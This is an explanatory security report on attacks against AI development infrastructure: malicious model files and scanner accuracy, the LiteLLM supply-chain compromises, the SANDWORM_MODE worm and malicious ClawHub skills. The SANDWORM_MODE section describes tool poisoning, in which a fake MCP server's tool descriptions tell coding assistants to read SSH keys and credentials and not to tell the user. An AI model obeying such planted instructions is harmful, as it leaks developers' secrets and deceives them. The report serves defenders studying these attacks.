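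Fickling's results are harder to reconcile. The two studies share 83 malicious files, yet Fickling missed 82 of 84 in one and about 1% of the malicious files it could read in the other. Ali and Case report that their version could not open PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. The two teams may also have counted different outputs as alarms, which would help explain PickleScan's very different false alarm rates. These rates therefore apply to the versions and set-ups tested, and a company choosing a scanner should test it on the kinds of models it uses.

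The number of misses also depends on what counts as malicious. ModelShield runs each model on an isolated machine and raises an alarm only if the model does something harmful there. Of the 37 malicious files it missed, 23 ran without doing any harm, and 16 of those only printed a message. Another nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, four had defects, and one contained no payload. Printing a message doesn't hurt the user, so counting those files as misses seems harsh. The nine files that lacked the right environment are more worrying because they could work on a victim's machine.

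DITTO traces a pickle's instructions without executing the risky ones, then asks a language model whether they look like normal loading. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it missed no malicious files. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24, all of them demonstrations. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it classified all 1,051 files correctly. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, roughly twenty times as long as the static scanners. Attackers can also put text in a file to try to mislead the language model. This failed to fool DITTO in one preliminary test, but that is too little evidence to show that DITTO reliably resists such attacks.

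A restricted loader allows a model to use only permitted functions, so protection does not depend on anyone reading and believing a warning. However, its mistakes can stop users from loading harmless models they want. *PickleBall* derives its list of permitted functions from the source code of the library that a model belongs to. It rejected every malicious model in its own dataset, and the best earlier loader loaded 22 percent fewer of the harmless ones.

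The developers of each new scanner tested it themselves, and laboratory collections contain far more malicious files than a hub does. Ali and Case also scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones. PickleScan caught 56 percent of these, ModelScan 29 percent, Fickling 80 percent and ModelAudit 93 percent. Because this comparison includes only malicious models that ModelShield detected, it does not measure how many ModelShield missed.

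### 352,000 issues or five malicious repositories?

Published counts of unsafe or malicious models on Hugging Face differ enormously. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories for the malspark project and found five malicious ones. The results differ because the two scans looked for different things and applied different standards, not because the number of malicious models collapsed in between.

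Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags any model that can run arbitrary code, regardless of its author's intent. The company argues that attackers can disguise a harmful payload as innocent code, so inspecting the payload cannot prove a model safe. This policy is sensible for a bank deciding which models to let in, but the published total is nearly useless as a count of malware because it includes researchers' harmless custom code and does not separate "unsafe" from "suspicious". In an earlier count that used a similar standard, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions that could run code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes a public database of the findings, where anyone can dispute a model's classification.

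The size of the scan is also easy to misread. The "4M" in Protect AI's title refers to 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Affected models had nearly seven issues each on average. The Next Web reported the version count as "more than four million models" in an article whose headline calls the repositories "full of malware".

Düzgün searched for poisoned chat templates and for programs hidden behind the weights of GGUF models, and counted a repository only if it was clearly malicious. Faisal reports that only about 7 percent of the repositories held GGUF files. Düzgün did not look for malicious pickles, Python files or setup scripts, so the count of five malicious repositories covers only one kind of attack. The scan also covered only what was online on 26 November, two days after Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX agent's repositories.

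Guardian would probably have missed the five models in malspark's total. Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems, reports that its own test files with poisoned templates passed every automated scan on Hugging Face, including scans by outside vendors. Guardian's total and malspark's may therefore have no models in common.

Ali and Case's scan gives a better idea of how common malicious pickles are. They found 41 in 105,000 models, or about one in 2,600, and another 105 among 224,164 models scanned by 19 August. But they describe only two models in each group as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests. Those four models in roughly 329,000 are about one in 82,000. Malspark's five in 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. The scans covered different formats and periods, but both suggest that models built to attack strangers are very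 rare on the hub.

### Why most alarms are false

This rarity is a problem even for an excellent scanner. Suppose a scanner catches all five of malspark's repositories and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an illustrative figure much lower than any static scanner achieved in the two benchmarks.

harmless repositories flagged = 0.001 × 3,273,384 ≈ 3,273

share of alarms that are real = 5 ÷ (5 + 3,273) ≈ 0.15 percent

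About one alarm in 650 is real. With DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7 percent, about one in 4,600 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only about 1.5 harmless repositories per million.

The 21 harmless "unsafe" files are what one would expect from this arithmetic, since malicious models are presumably even rarer among popular ones. Ali and Case also measured the effect directly by running four static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models and checking the pooled alarms by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight, or one in 71, were malicious. That proportion is higher than in the invented example because malicious models, by Ali and Case's broader definition, were far more common in this sample. ModelShield caught only five of the eight, because two of the others crashed before their payload ran and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing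 further with it.

A hub that deleted every model its scanners flagged in this sample would remove 557 harmless models along with eight malicious ones. JFrog says that its scanner eliminates 96 percent of the false positives from other scanners on Hugging Face. If that held for this sample, about 22 harmless models would still be flagged alongside the eight malicious ones, and someone could check those 30 models in a day or two.

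## How do attackers take over packages that AI developers trust?

Most of the malicious models on Hugging Face came from accounts with no reputation, so developers can avoid many of them by downloading only from well-known publishers. This precaution is less effective for software packages, because attackers have repeatedly published malware under the names of genuine, popular projects.

### Lookalikes and takeovers

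A lookalike package is a new package that imitates an established one. In typosquatting, the attacker may register a name that differs from the real one by a single letter and wait for someone to mistype it. People create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and most malware there arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM. A lookalike is fairly easy to spot because it has a slightly wrong name, no history and few users.

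In a takeover, the attacker gains publishing access to a genuine package and releases an infected version of it. The package's name, maintainers and history are all real, so checking them doesn't reveal the infection. Choosing well-known software doesn't help either. If anything, a popular package is a better target, because more machines will fetch the infected version before anyone notices.

According to PyPI, attackers can take over packages by exploiting a project's insecure repository, release process or logins, or by stealing publishing tokens from developers who install an already infected package. They can then use the tokens to take over those developers' packages too.

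Many users also accept new versions automatically. Developers can pin a dependency, which means naming the exact version they want, but PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. Of these, 88 percent allowed the infected versions of March 2026 to be installed. A developer who installed one of these packages could therefore receive the malware without choosing LiteLLM.

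### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known weaknesses. Many companies run Trivy automatically on their CI runners.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system on GitHub and extracted a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials. According to Mondoo's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33634*, the replacement took a few days, and an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to steal the new credentials as they appeared. Mondoo presents the theft only as a possibility, but it would explain how the attackers still had access on 19 March.

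On that day the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made build step that runs the scanner on GitHub. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, and anyone with sufficient access can move it to another version. A company whose build system used a tag to request an old, trusted version would receive the malware instead, even if the company had changed nothing. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned customers who had downloaded certain Trivy images between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March that their credentials might have been stolen.

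LiteLLM's build system used the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. As Dholakia and Jaff understand it, the compromised scanner ran during a routine security check and stole the publishing credentials from the shared build environment, including those for PyPI and two container image registries.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, so the project's GitHub page had no release matching version 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so running any Python program in the same environment could trigger the malware, even if the program did not use LiteLLM.

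#### What the malware took and how people found it

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) divides the malware's work into three stages. It first gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Finally, it tried to stay on the machine and spread. If it found a Kubernetes service account token, it read every secret in the cluster and tried to start a privileged container on each machine, from which it could install a backdoor. A single installation inside a training cluster could therefore have exposed everyone who used the cluster.

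FutureSearch, an AI company that uses LiteLLM to reach models from many providers, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. One of its engineers was using Cursor with an MCP plugin that depended on LiteLLM. The malware's startup file launched a second Python process to carry out the theft. That process read the same file and launched a third, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. FutureSearch considers this a bug in the malware. Without it, the engineer might have noticed nothing, because the theft had no visible effect.

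The engineer traced the problem with the help of Claude Code. Separately, the researcher Rami McCarthy identified LiteLLM from a clue and linked its build system to the Trivy attack within hours, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Warning other users was difficult because the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch inferred that the attackers very probably also controlled the LiteLLM author's account.

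#### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM says the infected versions were available for about 40 minutes. Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute window. PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads.

The two download counts imply broadly similar rates:

46,996 ÷ 46 minutes ≈ 1,020 downloads per minute

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 downloads per minute

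None of the totals gives the number of victims, and most of the difference between them comes from the length of the window. PyPI's figure is probably the better one, because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. In its timeline, the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute window would have closed before anyone had reported a problem.

### TeamPCP

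Researchers attribute the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to a group called TeamPCP. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* describes the group as financially motivated, and BoostSecurity Labs lists its habits as taunting, automation and destructive use of stolen credentials. According to a reconstruction by Datadog Security Labs, part of a monitoring software company, the campaign passed through Trivy, npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub account and the security company Checkmarx before reaching PyPI. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

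The security company Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. In its view, the attackers compromised LiteLLM because its build system happened to run Trivy. But a model gateway like LiteLLM was unusually valuable to them because it stores keys.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Seven months after the first attack, an attacker LiteLLM has not identified compromised the project again.

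### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 27 May 2026, a LiteLLM employee added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but failed to revoke the master key. Overwriting the file did not remove any copies that other people might already have made.

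An attacker used the key on 10 October. The Agent Platform needed access to GitHub to propose changes, and somebody had given it a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker took the token and used it to gain control of every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before especially sensitive actions, but not for tokens of this type.

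The attacker then stole more credentials, within a two-minute period late that evening according to The Hacker News. The attacker added code to temporary branches, which are side copies of a project, and GitHub's automation ran it. The code sent out whatever credentials the build system could reach, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. Minutes later the attacker deleted the records of both runs. The attacker also stole tokens for several other internal systems this way, and used them mainly to look for keys to model providers.

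LiteLLM noticed nothing for the next eleven days. On the morning of 21 October (UTC), the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release system build from a different repository, under the account Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. This name was also a lookalike, but it only had to get past an automated build. Strict approval rules blocked the first attempt, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off.

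LiteLLM's release approval rule should also have stopped the attacker. Normally, an authorised engineer has to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the company's office, has to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release together, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, and believes that the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention in the logs.

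An infected release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and infected Docker images followed within minutes. It was not yet five in the morning in California, and nobody at the company was watching. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

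The new malware also ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two components, one that stole credentials and one that gave the attacker continuing access. The malware had more targets than before, chosen to suit the victims. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (KIberblick, 2026), they included browser passwords, tokens for AI development tools and the model providers' keys stored in the gateway's own database.

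Martin reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access. Criminals do this to run models at someone else's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking.

### What had not been fixed

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
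|---|---|---|
| First way in | Infected Trivy scanner in the build system | Master key exposed on GitHub in May |
| Access used to publish | Stolen publishing credentials | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | About 47,000 (Hnyk) or over 119,000 (PyPI) | About 49,000 (Wiz) |
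| Official Docker images | Not affected | Infected for just over two and a half hours |

Both attacks went through the system LiteLLM uses to produce new versions, and LiteLLM had rebuilt much of that system between the two attacks. Attackers have also broken into running LiteLLM servers, but neither of these attacks involved that.

After March, Dholakia and Jaff promised to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, to replace long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones, and to sign releases so that users could check where they came from. These were sensible responses to the March attack, in which someone stole a publishing credential and used it from outside, but they offered little protection against an attacker who could issue commands to the release system itself. The company's system built and signed the malicious October version as it would any other,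 so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid.

The difference is clearest in the Docker images. In March they were the safe choice because LiteLLM built them from pinned versions, so they never included the infected packages. In October the attacker controlled the system that built them, and the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images, as did the label for the new version.

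Several weaknesses remained. An experimental tool held a token with power over the whole organisation. Code on a temporary branch could still reach valuable credentials through the build system, much as the Trivy scanner had done in March. The company also had no reliable way to ensure that an exposed key stopped working. LiteLLM had known about this key for months, and the Trivy team had known about its break-in before the attackers returned, so in both cases the decisive failure was an incomplete clean-up after an earlier, smaller incident.

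LiteLLM's one strong barrier was the approval device in the office, which a remote attacker could not copy, but the company had already removed the requirement to use it. The device might not have stopped this attack, given what the owner's token could do. Still, if the requirement had been in place, removing it would have been another conspicuous change for the attacker to make.

### How a worm automates the theft

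TeamPCP took five days to get from the malicious Trivy release to LiteLLM. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 had already automated the same cycle, using each stolen npm token to infect that developer's other packages. According to the CISA alert on the attack, the worm also uploaded stolen credentials to a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud, where other criminals could find them.

Automation puts small projects at risk as well as famous ones. A person who has stolen thousands of tokens will probably target a widely used package such as LiteLLM and ignore the rest, but a worm can infect a package with a few hundred users just as easily. That small package may be a dependency of something much larger. Later worms built on this automated method. SANDWORM_MODE, for example, also exploited AI coding assistants.

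Mini Shai-Hulud, the campaign of May 2026, added a further difficulty for defenders. It published infected versions that carried valid provenance attestations.

#### What an attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a piece of software was built. It typically names the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated job that produced the package. The build service helps create the signature while the job runs, so the project does not have to keep a signing key that someone could steal. Anyone who downloads the package can then check that it came from the named job and that nobody has altered it since.

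Attestations help against an attacker who has only a stolen publishing token. The attacker can upload a package from any computer but can't easily produce an attestation from the project's real build system. PyPI recommends attestations because they let users notice that a release did not come through the usual process. The March versions of LiteLLM would have stood out if the project had already been using attestations and its users had been checking them. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for this, only after the attack.

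An attestation does not prove that the code is harmless or that the project's maintainers meant to release it. Suppose a build job run by Mara, a hypothetical maintainer, downloads an infected tool that inserts malware into the package just before the job finishes. The attestation will correctly name Mara's repository, code and build job, even though the package is infected.

Mini Shai-Hulud's attestations could be valid only if the attackers used the projects' genuine build systems, either by running code inside a build or by using the temporary identity that the build service gives each job. The attacker behind October's signed LiteLLM release also used the project's genuine build system, but gained access to it with stolen GitHub tokens.

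An attestation records a package's origin. Once someone has found malware in the package by other means, investigators can use the attestation to identify which build system to examine. A user who treats a valid attestation as evidence that the package is safe may be worse off than one who has never heard of attestations.

#### The destructive switch

Mini Shai-Hulud also contained a destructive switch, code that would delete data if the malware lost its access. The standard response to a stolen token is to revoke it immediately, but doing so could trigger the deletion. Victims who know about the switch can disconnect the machine and remove the malware before revoking the token.

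The code shows that the worm could wipe files, but it does not confirm that the worm wiped anyone's. The threat may help an attacker even if it is never carried out, because a victim who hesitates to revoke the stolen token leaves it working for longer.

### Which companies lost something?

LiteLLM has given the fullest account of its own losses. The March attackers took its publishing credentials, and the October attacker took three GitHub tokens and tokens for several internal systems. In October the company decided to revoke all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached.

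FutureSearch confirmed that the March malware ran on one of its machines. It described the damage as minimal and said no user data had leaked. The crash may have limited the damage by alerting the company on the day of the attack.

Mini Shai-Hulud infected Mistral AI's official Python package, among others. The infected release shows that attackers could publish under the company's name, but it does not by itself show whether they took anything else, such as model weights or customer data.

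Much larger numbers appeared in August 2026, when the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock analysed data stolen in the March attack. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. TechRadar's list of affected organisations includes Cisco, Samsung, Salesforce, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group.

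CloudSEK warned that its figures "describe reconstructed exposure", as CPO Magazine reports, and do not prove that all 2,500 listed organisations were compromised. Its count of 434,000 pipelines is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads, and may include many repeated captures from the same systems. One download can infect many jobs if a company stores the package and reuses it, and malware that runs every time Python starts can send data from the same place repeatedly.

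Some of the exposure was real. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested leaked keys nearly five months after the attack and found that some still worked, according to TechRadar, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. Martin found no organisation affected by the October attack that had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but that was only five days after the malicious release. The scale of the March theft did not emerge until August.

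## How does a worm use AI coding assistants to steal and spread?

SANDWORM_MODE, the npm worm that the security company Socket disclosed in February 2026, spreads much like Shai-Hulud did. It also tampers with the coding assistants on a developer's machine so that they gather secrets for the attacker.

Two publisher accounts released the worm in 19 npm packages. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026), an analysis for the software security company Endor Labs, lists the package names. Eleven closely resemble the names of real packages. Three of these, claud-code, cloude and cloude-cod, imitate Anthropic's Claude tools. A fourth, opencraw, probably imitates OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users were already under attack by other means. Most of the other eight packages have unremarkable names such as format-defaults, which a developer could take for a small helper library.

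### From installation to the full payload

The worm starts when a program imports one of the packages. A few lines of code load a much larger file containing the scrambled worm, then unscramble and run it. The format-defaults package split the scrambled code into 44 fragments that looked like language settings, according to *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack*, an analysis by SafeDep, another company that makes tools for checking packages. If any step fails, the loader suppresses the error and the developer's own program keeps running.

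CrowdStrike writes that this disguise gets past many scanners that read a package when it is published. But Raj reports that Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication. A scanner can flag such a file without decoding it, because it is odd for a tiny text-colouring library to contain a huge unreadable file that decodes and runs itself, especially when the same author has just released several other lookalikes.

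On a developer's machine, the worm waits 5 to 30 seconds before its first theft. It then collects npm and GitHub tokens, environment variables whose names suggest secrets, and the contents of any password manager it can query. It also looks for cryptocurrency keys and sends those out immediately, since a thief with the key to a wallet can empty it at once.

The rest of the worm stays encrypted for another two to four days. SafeDep worked out how it sets the time:

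start of the full attack = time of installation + 48 hours + an extra wait calculated from the machine's name and the username

CrowdStrike gives the total delay as 48 to 96 hours, so the extra wait is at most two days. Because the extra wait depends on the machine, the full attack will probably start at different times for two colleagues who install the package at the same time.

Tests that run a suspicious package on an isolated machine typically last 30 to 120 seconds, according to Raj, so they would catch the first theft but miss everything the worm does after the delay. A delay of days also makes it harder for an investigator to connect the damage with the installation, because the company may have deleted the older records by then. The worm skips the delay on CI runners, because many of them exist for only a few minutes and would be gone before it acted.

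When the time comes, the worm decrypts its second part, writes it to a temporary file, loads it and deletes the file within milliseconds. This part has five modules, which spread the worm, send out stolen data, tamper with coding assistants, infect new code repositories and control a destructive switch.

### A false tool for the coding assistant

A coding assistant's settings file lists the MCP servers the assistant may use. When the assistant connects to a server, it receives a list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language. The assistant adds these descriptions to its language model's prompt, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call and what information to give it.

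SANDWORM_MODE takes advantage of this arrangement in four steps:

1. It writes a small MCP server into a hidden folder and gives it a randomly chosen name that sounds like a developer utility.
2. It searches for the settings files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, and adds its server next to the ones the developer already uses. CrowdStrike also lists VS Code, a widely used code editor, as a target.
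3. The assistant loads the new settings and receives the false server's tools. Every tool description ends with the same instruction, which is to read the developer's SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, npm tokens and environment files before using the tool, and to pass them along in an input called "context".
4. If the model obeys, the server receives the secrets as part of an ordinary tool call and saves them to a file.

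#### Why the assistant complies

This is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input and the model treats it as an instruction. When the text is in a tool's description, researchers call the attack tool poisoning, a name that *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits to the security company Invariant Labs.

A model can't simply ignore instructions in tool descriptions, because it needs them to use tools correctly. A legitimate description might well include an instruction to read a project's configuration file first, and the worm's text imitates such an instruction. Raj notes that the text presents reading credentials as a preparation step, names the exact files, specifies the format for the answer and includes an instruction not to mention any of this to the user. Each of these details makes the request resemble a technical specification.

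Researchers have tested similar attacks with harmless tools. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) used a tool that adds two numbers but has a hidden instruction in its description to read sensitive configuration files. MCPTox, a larger test summarised in *Weighing the Envelope*, ran 1,348 malicious cases against 20 common agent set-ups. The agents generally failed to resist, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, possibly because they are better at following detailed instructions, including an attacker's.

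Other evidence suggests that assistants are relatively hard to attack through tool descriptions. *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that earlier prompt injection methods succeed far less often from a tool's description than from the results a tool returns. Raj does not report testing the worm's instruction on a real assistant, so that analysis does not show how often it would have worked on the products the worm targeted.

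#### What the developer sees

The developer may see nothing unusual, since they ask for help with some code and get a normal answer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the model reads a poisoned description that the interface doesn't show to the user. The false server does appear in the assistant's settings file, but under a name that a busy developer would probably accept. If the assistant asks permission to open each file, a request to read an SSH key during an ordinary coding task could expose the attack, unless the developer has turned these requests off or approves them without reading.

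The worm already runs with the developer's permissions, so it could open these files without the assistant. Going through the assistant attracts less attention, because coding assistants open files all day. It also lets the attack continue after the developer deletes the infected package, because the entry in the settings file remains and the assistant loads the false server in every new session.

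In the version that Endor Labs analysed, however, this part of the worm seems to have been unfinished. Raj found that the false server only saved the secrets on the victim's own disk and could not send them anywhere, and that no other part of the worm collected the file. CrowdStrike describes the same feature as making assistants "silently read and exfiltrate" secrets, which fits its apparent purpose but goes beyond what the code Raj examined could do. The attacker might have planned to fetch the file later or to add the missing function in an update. These findings show that the worm could plant a poisoned tool in several assistants, but not that any secret left a machine this way.

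#### Keys for nine model providers

The worm steals the keys for language-model services without involving the assistant. It searches environment variables and settings files for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Groq, Together, Fireworks, Replicate, Mistral and Cohere. It then checks each one against the provider's format, as Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports from Socket's research. This check removes placeholder text.

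The worm also looks for language models running on the victim's machine. One module is designed to use one of these, a small DeepSeek coding model, to rewrite the worm's code so that every copy looks different. This would give scanners that search for known pieces of code less to match. The attacker had switched the module off in the samples that Raj and SafeDep analysed.

### Three ways of spreading

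The worm's method of spreading depends on which credentials it finds.

With an npm token, the worm infects up to 100 packages that the victim maintains, starting with the most downloaded. It waits between 30 seconds and five minutes after each one. It publishes the infected code as small updates, which many projects install automatically.

The worm uses a GitHub token to add a "carrier", a malicious package the attacker controls, to the dependencies of the repositories that the token can reach. If the token allows, the worm makes this change directly. Otherwise, it opens a pull request, a proposal to change the code, and sets it to merge automatically where the project permits this.

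The worm also adds an automated job to these repositories. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from code that outsiders propose, but the worm uses a type of job that can read the secrets of the project receiving the proposal. The job sends those secrets to the attacker. The attacker can therefore steal a company's publishing credentials even if none of its developers installed one of the 19 packages, as long as someone else with access to its repositories did.

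If neither of these works, the worm tries the victim's SSH access. It copies a repository to the machine, adds the carrier package and uploads the changed version.

#### Infecting new repositories

Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, can run small scripts called hooks before certain actions. It can also copy a standard set of hooks into each new repository on a machine. SANDWORM_MODE adds its own hooks to that set, so every repository the developer later creates or downloads contains them. SafeDep found that the worm also searches for existing repositories and adds hooks to as many as 50.

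The hooks run whenever the developer saves or uploads a set of changes. If somebody has removed the carrier package from the project's dependencies, the hooks put it back. They also send any npm tokens they find to the attacker, so if a developer replaces a stolen token but leaves the hooks in place, the new token will be stolen too. Cleaning up requires removing the hooks, the false MCP server and the original package before issuing new credentials.

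### How finished was the worm, and whom did it infect?

Raj and SafeDep both found the destructive switch turned off in the samples they examined. CrowdStrike writes that if the worm can neither spread nor send out data, the switch destroys every file in the user's home folder that the user can change. CyberScoop's *Malware is targeting AI tools in software development environments* also describes the destruction as automatic. SafeDep's copy of the settings is consistent with both accounts, since it contains the condition CrowdStrike describes and a separate entry that disables the whole function. An infected machine with the settings SafeDep published would not have lost its files, but the attacker could have enabled the function in a later version by changing that entry.

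Another sign of haste is that the package yarsg, an imitation of the popular yargs, lacked the file that should have contained the worm. SafeDep thinks the attacker most likely forgot to include it and may have launched the campaign too early. But Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against hostile groups, told CyberScoop that the worm was "well thought-through, and well developed". Both views fit the code, which combines a mature method of stealing and spreading with several unfinished experiments.

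Nobody has publicly identified the worm's author. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* reports that Socket saw the hallmarks of Shai-Hulud in the worm, but Shai-Hulud's methods were well known by then and anyone could have copied them. Meyers doubts that TeamPCP was involved. He thinks the worm could belong to a government or to criminals who wanted to sell access to other organisations. CrowdStrike had not determined its purpose after four months of study.

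The number of victims is also unknown. Endor Labs, SafeDep and CrowdStrike name no victims in their analyses and give no count of infected machines. Raj calls the worm an operational campaign and says the investigation confirmed active exploitation, but the evidence in that analysis comes from the packages themselves. CrowdStrike's published picture of a detection shows a simulation of the worm. After Socket's warning, Cloudflare shut down the services that received the stolen data, GitHub removed the repositories and accounts involved, and npm deleted the packages. In July, it was still unclear whether SANDWORM_MODE remained active.

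### Malicious skills on ClawHub

SANDWORM_MODE has to infect a machine before it can give an assistant false instructions, but on ClawHub, users install such instructions themselves. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer and can use their files, programs and online accounts. The marketplace's add-ons, called skills, teach the agent particular tasks. A skill is mainly a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. In early 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish one, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company.

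The first malicious skills appeared on 27 January 2026, and hundreds followed within days. Most looked like tools for cryptocurrency trading, YouTube or office work. Their documentation included instructions for installing a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users received a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't easily open. Mac users received a command to paste into their terminal. This command usually installed Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi (2026), a security company that audited the marketplace.

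A person may read such a skill's documentation and install the helper program, or the agent may read it and either run the command itself or ask the person to. Trend Micro describes agents presenting the fake requirement to their users as a normal part of the setup, after which a dialog box asks for the computer's password. People who would distrust a download link from a stranger may be less careful when their own assistant passes it on.

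A few skills used other methods. Koi found two working prediction-market search tools that also opened a connection to the attacker's server each time the user ran a search. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's settings file, which can contain API keys for model providers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3 percent) relied on the fake requirement.

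#### Why the counts differ

Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Acronis, a backup and security software company, later reported 575, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*. Other totals range from 76, in *Technical Report* (2026), to 1,184. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) gives another early count.

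| Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub around 1 February |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Skills from seven accounts, by 3 February |
| Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, by 5 February |
| Koi, update | 824 | Running total on 16 February, when ClawHub had over 10,700 skills |
| Acronis | 575 | Skills from 13 accounts |
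| *MalSkillBench* | 703 | Public samples collected for research |
| *Technical Report* | 76 | Skills that researchers had confirmed by hand |

Some of the differences come from timing, since the marketplace almost quadrupled between Koi's two counts and attackers kept uploading malicious skills while ClawHub was deleting them. The counts also use different standards of proof. The 76 in *Technical Report* exclude skills that its scanner had flagged but nobody had yet reviewed. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many scanners, warns that many skills look dangerous only because of careless code, so a count of every flagged skill would include badly written skills as well as malware.

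The gap between Acronis and Antiy CERT has a more specific source. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* reports that Acronis traced 334 skills to an account called hightower6eu and 199 to another called sakaen736jih. Antiy CERT attributes 677 and 390 packages to the same two accounts. These differences account for most of the gap:

(677 − 334) + (390 − 199) = 534 of the 609 by which the totals differ

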